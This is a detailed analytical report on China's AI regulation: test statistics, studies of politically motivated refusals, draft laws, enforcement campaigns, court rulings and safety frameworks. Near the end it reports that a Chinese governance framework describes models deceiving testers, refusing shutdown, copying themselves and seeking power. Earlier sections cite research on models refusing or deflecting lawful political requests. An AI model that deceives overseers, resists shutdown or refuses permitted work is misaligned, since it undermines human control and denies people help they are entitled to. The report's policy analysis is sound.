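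One addition requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. The rules for models on a user's device could affect open-weight models that people run on their own machines, though it is unclear how anyone would enforce these rules. A companion standard on annotation requires fine-tuning on at least 200 examples for each risk. Its drafters also cut the minimum share of annotation work devoted to safety from 30% to 3%, a large concession to developers.

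### What a 90% pass mark can detect

Suppose a company samples 1,000 answers, each with the same independent chance of being clean, and the model passes if at least 900 are clean. If the model's true rate is 88%, the expected number of clean answers is 880, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. A score of 900 is almost two standard deviations above the expected number, so the model will pass by luck about 3% of the time. A model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes about half the time, and one at 92% passes about 99% of the time.

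So the test distinguishes an 88% model from a 92% one quite well if the company takes it only once. But the standard does not limit the number of attempts. With ten independent samples, the 88% model would have roughly a one-in-four chance of passing at least once, which is one reason for officials to run their own tests.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before the provider's filters remove anything, and the questions are chosen to target risky subjects. Users should see a much smaller share of bad answers than the test allows, so the mark is less lax than it may look for a state that bans this content outright. An average also suits the harm the rules mostly address. One insulting or politically unacceptable answer does limited damage, and the provider can block it and retrain the model. A censor cares about how often such answers reach the public, and a sample of 1,000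 estimates that reasonably well.

Even for content, a model can fail an entire topic without lowering its average much. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism, about 25 will appear in the sample. A model could get all of them wrong and still score 97.5%.

The approach fails for failures that are rare and very severe. If a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon in one of every 10,000 answers to questions of the kind in the bank, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no such answer. If the sample does contain one, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as for a rude remark about somebody's age. Even with no failures in 1,000 answers, the true rate could be as high as about one in 330, at the usual 95% confidence level.

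To find such failures, testers have to look for the worst thing a model will do, not its average behaviour. They can try to trick it into misbehaving, which is known as red teaming, or measure whether it has a dangerous ability, but the standard requires neither. Bit Wise points out that the standard's question-and-answer tests don't include deliberate attempts to get round a model's refusals, although a separate 2024 standard on machine learning covers resistance to attack.

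### How Chinese models answer political questions

Outsiders cannot see what companies submit to the CAC, but they can question the finished models. In their 2026 article *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They usually asked each question 100 times.

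When questioned in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were plainly false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, although BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range. All but one of the Chinese models dated from 2023, so these results are for an early generation.

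*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a more revealing design. Each request asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and its versions differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the cities were Chinese and directed the user to official channels.

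The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising other people, compared with 33% of those that only expressed a view. The difference remained when the activity *supported* the government, at 54% against 24%. This resembles older findings about Chinese social media, where censors removed calls to collective action more readily than criticism. It is also consistent with the filing rule, which refers to "social mobilisation". However, the models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four could generally tell such criticism from mobilisation when the researchers asked them to classify it, so a failure to distinguish the two does not explain the refusals.

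A count of refusals misses answers that avoid helping without openly refusing. These made up 2% of answers to political requests in English but 23% in Chinese, where the models gave heavily qualified replies or suggested official channels. A model that deflects this way might even do well on the standard's list of questions it must not refuse, depending on whether the assessor counts deflections as refusals.

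None of this proves that regulation causes the difference. Chinese developers also train on text from an internet that the state has censored for decades, and they may have made their models more cautious about every sensitive subject. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations. If censored training data were the main cause, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence that general caution or weak technology doesn't fully explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This timing suggests that regulation may matter, but ChatGLM also came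 from a university, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

No Chinese regulator approves American models, yet in Liu and colleagues' experiment they refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Fortune (2026) reports that a *Nature* study of Chinese media identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it covered. Some of this censorship evidently reaches models through training data, without any order to the developer.

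Comparisons of overall refusal rates are even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues matched 58 political requests with 58 equally harmful non-political ones, and found that Chinese models were especially reluctant to answer the political ones, by 18 percentage points. But assigning the models to countries at random would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out two permissive American models. Some recorded refusals may also reflect a lack of knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its method sometimes counted a model as refusing when it had only said that it did not know the politician in question.

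Another way to isolate censorship is to test models with true statements that are unwelcome to the Chinese government. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 such claims, including that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, and compared how readily 19 models worked with these and with harmless political claims. The difference was under 10 points for ten models, but for models from two Chinese laboratories it was large enough to show that part of their apparent caution about disinformation was political censorship.

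Regulation is probably an important cause, because Chinese companies must pass a refusal test before launch and their models answer questions about China so differently from other questions. How much it contributes is still unknown. Researchers could learn the most by comparing a model's answers before its first submission to the CAC with its answers after the last, both with and without filters. Companies give officials much of the material needed for this comparison, but researchers have no access to it.

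## Why does China regulate AI piece by piece instead of by one law?

China has no national AI law and relies on ministries' rules, backed by older statutes. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI Law to be submitted to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" (translation by AI Safety in China).

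The language became firmer again in 2026. On 11 May the State Council's new plan called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation for AI's healthy development, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars. The Standing Committee's plan, released the same day, was more guarded. It called for officials to proceed with research and drafting but set no date for the committee to debate a text.

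The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that co-signed the Interim Measures, later made two statements about AI legislation. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said on 31 July that China would speed up the AI Law's progress. On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

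That is a stronger commitment than the 2025 plan, but Wang gave no date, and the planning agency cannot pass a law. "Comprehensive legislation" also does not have to mean a single statute, since Wang was describing the main pillars of a system of laws and regulations. The agency's interest is also largely economic. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that Jiang talked at the July briefing about AI's effects on growth, jobs and income distribution.

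### The arguments for waiting, and for a law

Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the unofficial drafts of an AI law, argued in two 2025 newspaper essays that China's approach was evolving, not stalling. Zhang thinks AI touches too many existing laws for one new statute to be enough, and would put rules on driver assistance, for example, in the Road Traffic Safety Law. In Zhang's view, ministries can meanwhile issue "small, fast, and targeted" rules, and a comprehensive law can come later.

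Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), one of the scholars Legal Daily interviewed, similarly argued that industries use AI in such different ways that a law covering all of them could end up as a list of empty principles. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which has English excerpts of the interview, calls this "excessive generality". Narrow rules, court cases and local experiments also give legislators something to copy when they do write a general law.

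Several experts interviewed for Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) brought up the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to regulate early on, when nobody knows what its harms will be, but by the time the harms are clear, it has spread and is hard to change. This is an argument for rules that are easy to revise, which need not be narrow. In China, though, narrow rules are mostly also easy to revise, because ministries can change their own rules quickly.

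Zhi and Zhang both want a comprehensive law eventually. Two articles in state media in April 2026 were more hostile to the idea, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). One said conditions were "not ripe", and the other said a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. For Zhi, conditions will be ripe when legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. It's hard to see how anyone would know when legislators understood enough, and they might never do so if AI keeps changing at its present speed.

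The best argument for a law is that ministries' rules can't settle some legal questions, such as whether training AI on a book infringes copyright. Some Chinese books now carry a notice forbidding anyone to train AI on them, and the Interim Measures require providers not to infringe intellectual property. But Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by Procuratorial Daily, points out that a court can use the Measures only as evidence of how careful a provider should have been. China needs an amended Copyright Law or guidance from its highest court to settle the copyright question.

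A law could also set out which government body decides what. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school and Legal Daily's other interviewee, thinks this should be one of its main purposes. The agencies now avoid settling who is in charge by issuing rules jointly, as five of them did with the rule on companion chatbots.

### What the scholars' drafts would add

The State Council's 2023 announcement prompted legal scholars to write their own AI laws. None of these drafts has any official status. At least four groups have now published one:

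| Group | Form | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| CASS, led by Zhou Hui | About 30 pages, now in version 3.0 | Licences for high-risk uses, protection of whistleblowers |
| China University of Political Science and Law, led by Zhang Linghan | About 30 pages | A broad statute that favours open-source AI |
| Nanjing University, led by Chen Kun | 13 pages | Principles, with the details left to later rules |
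| Zhejiang University | 99 articles in eight chapters | Users' rights, fewer overlapping procedures for companies |

AI Safety in China (2025) describes a whistleblower clause, Article 70, that the CASS group added in March 2025. It would protect people who report serious harms, security risks or violations of the law, including the deliberate distortion of security assessment results. Companies would need internal reporting channels, the central government would open its own, and anyone who retaliated would face penalties. The protection would matter a good deal because companies write and mark their own tests, and an employee is the person most likely to know that a result is false. The Interim Measures let users complain to the authorities but do not protect a provider's staff.

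The same draft would require the government to review its AI rules and change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety. It would also let developers of open-source models train on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opt out, an issue of the kind that ministries cannot settle by themselves.

Nanjing's draft, published on 9 April 2026, is a "basic law" that Chen wants to accompany three other statutes, on risk, on innovation and on the public sector's use of AI. Article 25 bans uses such as terrorism, manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 lists high-risk activities, including AI in courts, hiring, finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Other articles divide duties between developers, providers, deployers and users, and give rights to people affected by AI. The draft also limits how the state may use AI.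 A rule from the internet regulator would be a weak way to do that, because it would have to restrain bodies as powerful as the regulator.

The Zhejiang group released its draft on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Scholars told Caixin in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The Zhejiang group wants companies to face fewer steps before release, whereas the CASS draft would add a licence for high-risk uses.

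It is unclear how much any of this influences the government. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, many of the academic debates seem to have little effect on policy. Sheehan's history of the earlier rules gives scholars a larger role, but ministries issued those rules, and their drafters could borrow a single clause from a think tank.

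### Labels that travel with a file

The labelling rule in force since September 2025 builds on the deep synthesis rule. It pairs a label people can see or hear with a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file.

The visible label is meant for viewers, while platforms can use the hidden one to identify AI content if the visible one is removed. Suppose someone uses an app to make a video of a flood that never happened. The app must put a notice on the video and add a hidden label to the file identifying it as AI-generated. If the user crops out the notice and uploads the video to a social media platform, the hidden label may still be there. The platform must check for it and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares that AI made the video, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is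 no declaration either, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI-generated content. Before listing an app, app stores must ask the developer whether it generates content with AI and check its labelling documents.

Zheng Fei, a professor of evidence law, told Procuratorial Daily that the labels turn an abstract question of legal fault into something people can verify and trace. The evidence that they work is thin so far. The newspaper cites a late 2025 survey by an unnamed university team, which found that people's tendency to question content of unknown origin had risen by nearly 40%. The team also said that tracing the source in one cross-border fake news case took 12 hours instead of the usual 72. One case is weak evidence of the average tracing time, and the newspaper does not explain how the team measured scepticism.

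It also reports that plenty of AI content in short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams still has no label. This isn't surprising, since a screenshot does not copy the original file's metadata, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the labels off.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025 the legislature revised for the first time the Cybersecurity Law, which dates from 2017. Under the new Article 20, which deals with AI, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety oversight. The state will also promote the use of AI in cybersecurity.

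AI Safety in China (2025) notes that the clause sits in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity, and that it creates no binding obligations for developers. The clause also doesn't mention any specific dangers, including the use of AI in cyberattacks, which one might have expected a cybersecurity law to address.

Zhi nevertheless calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for AI that is trustworthy, reliable and controllable. Both descriptions can be right. Ministries' rules need a basis in a higher-ranking legal text, and the CAC can now cite a statute that mentions AI oversight, which it could not do before this revision. It is less certain whether such a general clause could support a demanding new duty, such as mandatory tests for dangerous abilities.

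### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, a partner or a relative. The CAC published a draft rule on these services in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. It took effect on 15 July. According to AI Safety in China, the agencies relaxed several duties for adults' services in the final version but tightened the protection of children.

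The draft covered all human-like AI. Article 2 of the final rule covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and explicitly excludes everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. This spares many companies that the rule wasn't really aimed at. It also makes some services hard to classify, because people confide in general-purpose chatbots too, and a service can become someone's companion even if its developer didn't design it as one.

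The rules for emergencies also changed. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. A large service would have needed trained staff on call at all hours. Article 13 now requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures", including offering help, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final version is easier to comply with, but a person in crisis may never reach a human at the company.

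Article 14 bans virtual partners, family members and other virtual intimate relationships for minors. Providers need a parent's consent for users under 14, and must offer several modes for different age groups, whereas the draft required only one. Article 8 prohibits content that could provoke extreme emotions in children, encourage bad habits or lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour. These duties depend on knowing which users are children. The identity checks in the deep synthesis rule should help, but a teenager could still avoid them by using a parent's phone.

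The agencies also renamed the "service regulation" chapter "service promotion and regulation", and added childcare and support for people with special needs to the uses they encourage.

### Do regulators learn, or do they leave gaps?

Regulating piece by piece is fast. The companion rule took effect about seven months after it was drafted, and the Interim Measures took four. By contrast, the Cybersecurity Law was not revised for eight years, and the State Council first announced a draft AI Law more than three years ago, but it has not appeared.

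It is unclear whether regulators learn quickly from experience. The clearest changes to both the Interim Measures and the companion rule came between the draft and the final text, before either rule had applied to anyone. Critics can point out impractical duties at that stage, but nobody can yet know which duties prevent harm. The labelling rule is a better example of learning from experience, since it extended an existing duty after more than two and a half years, partly by covering the platforms where people see the content. But the only public evidence of its results is one survey and one anecdote. The regular reviews proposed in the CASS draft would at least require the government to look for such evidence.

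Regulators also make much of the adjustment outside binding rules. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC did not rush to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's updates to the Safety Governance Framework. TC260 can revise the framework every year, but companies don't have to follow it.

Courts have been dealing with some of the gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. *规则转译* (Sun Haoliang, 2026) describes it as the court's first systematic guidance of its kind. Unless a law provides otherwise, a developer, provider or user is liable only if they were at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was and whether anyone could technically have prevented the harm. Physical products such as self-driving cars fall under product liability instead. This gives judges a workable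 method, but victims may struggle to prove fault, because the best evidence of a provider's carelessness could be in documents that only the company and the regulator have seen.

Cities are experimenting too. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, describes local legislation as exploratory work for national rules on AI safety. According to Huang's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026), Hangzhou's draft regulation of August 2026 has a separate chapter on open-source AI, with graded safety assessments and some protection from liability over open-source data. The Interim Measures do not mention open-source models, so this could be a useful trial. But the city's development commission drafted the regulation to promote the local AI industry, and legislators may learn more from it about attracting AI companies than about restraining them.

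Narrow rules can both overlap and leave gaps. A company with a companion chatbot has to follow the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling, companions and perhaps ethics review, each with its own paperwork. Yet a powerful model that a company keeps in-house may fall under almost none of them.

A single law would not necessarily fix that. Nanjing's list of high-risk activities consists mostly of uses, such as hiring and policing, and the abilities it mentions are ones like mass dissemination and "social mobilization". The lead drafters of the CASS and China University of Political Science and Law texts went further in a *Science* article written with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others. They argued for simplifying the existing rules, possibly through one AI law, and for "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open-source ones to cause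 extreme harm.

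## How are the rules enforced?

The CAC and its local offices enforce the AI rules mainly through quick orders to individual companies and through campaigns that last several months. From mildest to most severe, they can:

1. summon the company's managers to discuss a problem, a practice known as *yuetan*;
2. order the company to correct it, often by a deadline, and issue a warning;
3. have app stores remove the product;
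4. suspend or close the service;
5. fine the company under another law, since the Interim Measures set no fine;
6. pass the case on for criminal prosecution.

The order is only approximate, because a large company may lose much more from a week outside the app stores than from a fine. *A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, quotes the penalties in the Personal Information Protection Law. Officials can fine a company up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct a violation, and more in serious cases. They can also fine the managers responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.

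Criminal cases against providers seem to be rare. A bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree lists a case heard on appeal in January 2026 as China's first in which an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over obscene content. Police also pursue users, whom the penalties in the Interim Measures don't cover. In March 2025 a user named Xu had an app's AI feature write a story about a celebrity who had gambled away a fortune, and many readers took it to be about the singer Jay Chou. The police published their findings four days later, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

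### The number of filed services

The filing makes one part of enforcement simple, because officials and app stores can check whether a public AI product has a number.

| Period | New filings | Total filed at end of period | Total registered apps at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | Not available |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 955 |

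The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2023 figure is the total minus 2024's new filings. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest totals come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The CAC accepted about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations of products that call another company's filed model have grown faster, more than doubling in 2026. More companies are evidently building on existing models instead of taking their own through the full filing procedure.

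Officials have also tried to speed up the procedure. In February 2026, GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported on a Beijing press conference at which officials said one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than any other place in China. One consultancy estimates that filing takes longer, three to six months. The city was advertising itself to AI companies and may have started counting later than an applicant would.

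### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

The CAC runs recurring clean-up campaigns under the name *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). In April 2026 it began a two-phase campaign against the misuse of AI. The table combines the CAC's July notice on the first phase with its September notice on the second.

| | Phase one, reported 6 July | Phase two, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake accounts |
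| Products acted against | Over 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents | Over 2,400 websites and apps |
| Pieces of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

In the first phase, officials also removed nine open-source datasets and more than 1,300 AI-related goods on sale online. Nine datasets is a small number, but their removal shows that the CAC will act against training data as well as finished services.

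Much of the work fell to private companies. Huawei's app store added a check for filings and labels, and other phone makers retested apps that were already on sale. Douyin, Weibo and other platforms expanded the databases of faces and voices they use to detect impersonation. Relying on companies lets a fairly small regulator reach a very large number of products, but it also means that platforms' employees or software make many of the decisions.

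The counts are hard to interpret. The 14,000 include agents, which users can often set up on a platform in a few minutes. The Chinese verb for what officials did to the 14,000 (*chuzhi*, "dealt with") could mean anything from a correction to a closure, and the CAC gives no breakdown. The figure therefore doesn't show that most AI products in China were illegal, even though fewer than 1,600 services and apps had completed a filing or registration at the end of June.

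Counts from different announcements cannot be safely combined. The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary from early May, gives a figure for missing labels alone. That figure is larger than the account totals of both phases together, so it must come from a different count or campaign.

The September notice describes seven groups of offenders, and six of them are social media accounts. Some had used AI to rewrite classics such as *Journey to the West* with lurid plots. Others had invented disasters, put celebrities' faces on dancers or made disturbing cartoons for children. The last group is AI products whose agents had produced sexual content and other material harmful to minors. The CAC listed possible penalties for those that refused to make corrections, including warnings, fines, removal and closure. It masked the names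 (one product appears as "N**t") and did not say which penalty applied to which product.

### ByteDance and the missing labels

Officials began enforcing the labelling rule within three months of its taking effect. In November 2025 they acted against "a batch of" mobile apps, summoning the operators, setting deadlines for corrections, and removing or shutting down some apps, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). In February 2026 they took action against accounts that spread unlabelled falsehoods.

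On 28 April 2026 the CAC acted against a much larger company, announcing that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content properly: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rule. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings.

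They also penalised the individuals responsible, but Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details. None of the news reports mentions a fine on the company or a removal from app stores. The CAC was willing to publicly embarrass one of the country's most important AI companies, but the sanctions it disclosed were near the lightest end of the range of penalties.

That may be enough to get a company to add labels, which are cheap, but it is less likely to make every company comply all the time. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an analysis in the newsletter ocpl, argues that regulators mostly try to keep violations within a tolerable range and rely on repeated campaigns to deter companies. The CAC's record on labels fits this well. It acted in November, February and April, then made labels a target of the first phase of its campaign.

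Outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance was punished lightly without seeing the decisions. They would need to know how many videos lacked labels, for how long, whether the company had been warned before, and what a small company paid for the same violation. They also can't tell how often officials settle a case with a summons and never announce it, which could be the most common outcome.

### What the courts add

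The CAC can punish a provider, but a person harmed by a chatbot usually has to sue to get compensation. The best-known case so far began in early 2025, when a man named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus and kept defending it after he tried to correct it (Song and Wang, 2026, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*).

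In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI provider was not liable. According to a summary of the judgment, the court found that the provider had taken reasonable care by using the accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that answers could be wrong. In another case, over criminal charges that an AI had made up, the court held the provider liable. The newspaper of China's courts mentions both rulings in its account of how the Supreme People's Court came to write national guidance.

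Article 7 of the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion applies the opinion's general rule, that liability depends on fault, to chatbots. If a chatbot falsely says that a teacher was convicted of fraud, the teacher can notify the provider, giving a real identity and some initial evidence. If the provider then fails to take timely action, such as stopping the false answers, it is liable for the damage. If it acts promptly, it will probably escape liability, unless the teacher can show that it was careless in some other way. A user who deliberately tricks a chatbot into defaming somebody is also liable.

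Stopping a model from repeating a false claim is harder than deleting a post. A provider can block the teacher's name, but the model may still repeat the accusation when a user describes the teacher without naming them. The article requires "necessary measures", and judges will have to decide how much a provider must do.

If waiting for a trial would cause victims of sexual deepfakes damage that is hard to repair, a court can order the user, the platform and the AI provider to act at once, according to *China Youth Daily*. The opinion also helps copyright holders prove infringement. They have to show that the AI produced the work and that it is substantially similar to the original. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how it trained and runs the model, because nobody else can get that evidence. These cases could reveal details that companies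 have so far given only to the CAC.

Other parts of the opinion favour developers. They can generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, if the person has not refused and the effect on them is not major. According to the court's summary, people who release code modules free as open source can avoid liability if they have disclosed what the code does and its safety risks. It isn't clear whether a judge would treat a model's trained parameters as a code module. The court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission infringes copyright, because the people it consulted disagreed too much.

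The judges have been open about protecting the industry. In March 2026 the court's president told the legislature that courts had allowed a "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). According to the *People's Daily*, the fault rule is meant to keep a young industry from bearing too much liability. But members of the committee that approved the opinion wanted to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

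### Did the rules slow the industry?

Abiri and Huang argued in 2023 that China had chosen to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. They pointed to earlier Chinese technology industries, such as online platforms and digital finance, where the government first tolerated companies that tested legal limits, then tightened control. They thought the slowdown would also benefit other countries by giving them time to write rules and weakening a "race to the bottom" between developers.

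Abiri and Huang's legal argument concerns the phrase "effective measures". They say Chinese law often judges whether a measure was effective by its result, so a provider that tried hard to prevent false answers could still be at fault if its chatbot produced one. Because the Interim Measures also treat providers as producers of content, Abiri and Huang expected companies to become extremely careful.

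In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang came to nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the Interim Measures and local AI laws protected the public very little and mainly showed officials, investors and companies that the state wanted AI to grow. In this account, a law can change behaviour by signalling what the state wants, even if officials rarely punish anyone for breaking it.

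Zhang also explained why the state would hold back. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. In 2023 it was trying to revive a weak economy, and American restrictions on chip exports made it more anxious to keep up. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not yet become a serious threat to political stability. Zhang expected lenient rules to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. She also saw a risk that regulation could lag behind the technology and allow accidents or even disasters.

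The Hangzhou judgment is evidence against Abiri and Huang's reading of "effective measures". The AI's answer was wrong, but the court excused the provider because it had taken reasonable precautions. The Supreme People's Court has since made fault the general rule. But these are civil cases, and the CAC does not have to apply the same test when it punishes a provider. Abiri and Huang's reading may still be about right for banned political content.

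The filing figures are also evidence against the idea that officials deliberately slowed the industry. A company needs a filing number to launch, so officials could have slowed the industry by leaving applications unanswered. Instead they accepted more every year. The best evidence for Abiri and Huang's view is the slow start. There were only 64 filings by the end of 2023, and in February of that year regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. But 64 filings could mean either that officials held companies back or that few companies had a model ready. The CAC doesn't publish the number of applications or how long each one waited, which would settle the question.

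Growth since then has been very fast:

- CAICT estimates that China's AI industry grew 40% in 2025, to over 1.2 trillion yuan. The part that makes models and development frameworks almost tripled, although it accounts for only 7% of the total.
- Generative AI had over 700 million users in China by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Over the previous year the authorities had issued about 20 AI-related regulations.
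- AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, as the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports.
- Worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion by July 2026, according to an industry bulletin. That month it also carried a report that the American government planned to restrict companies' use of these models, which would make little sense if they were far behind.

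These figures show that the rules did not stop the industry from growing, but they may still have slowed it. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the rules. The downloads are especially weak evidence, because the Interim Measures do not cover services for users abroad. The user figures are hard to interpret because Chinese chatbots don't have to compete openly with ChatGPT at home, and Abiri and Huang themselves saw protection from foreign rivals as one likely aim of the rules. The rules could have delayed a Chinese company's launch by some months and then given it a larger market.

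Zhang's account of the state's motives fits the evidence better. Officials approve more and more services, judges openly make allowances for innovation, and the known sanctions on ByteDance were mild. However, Zhang's own paper describes the filing as a licence that no other country required at the time, and lenient regulators do not usually demand one. The CAC seems to apply strict rules before launch about what a model may say, and to be fairly forgiving about most other failures afterwards.

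The case that the rules barely protect the public has weakened since 2024. In April that year, the Beijing Internet Court held that cloning a person's recognisable voice without consent can violate their rights, Newsgd reports. Since then, China has introduced labels on AI content and rules for children's companion chatbots, and courts have issued orders against deepfakes. It is unclear how well these measures work, because the CAC reports how much content it removed, not whether fewer people were deceived or hurt.

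Zhang's warning about accidents and disasters is harder to test against the enforcement record, because officials have hardly used these powers on such dangers. The closest example in the two campaign notices is one clause in the first, which praises the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with AI.

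## Do the rules cover catastrophic risks?

China's binding rules on generative AI contain almost nothing aimed at catastrophic risks. Officials and their advisers deal with these risks mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that TC260 has published every September since 2024. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes models that have deceived their testers and refused to shut down.

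### How misuse and loss of control entered the texts

TC260 had warned about deception, self-copying and weapons before the framework existed. It dropped that warning from the draft national standard on generative AI in May 2024, but four months later it published version 1.0 of the framework, which covers the same dangers at more length. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from around that time, Concordia AI left open whether the final standards would include these concerns. The final standard on generative AI services leaves them out.

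Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, version 1.0 did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, from September 2025, the scenario begins with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence. Version 2.0 also added a principle on preventing loss of control, which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival.

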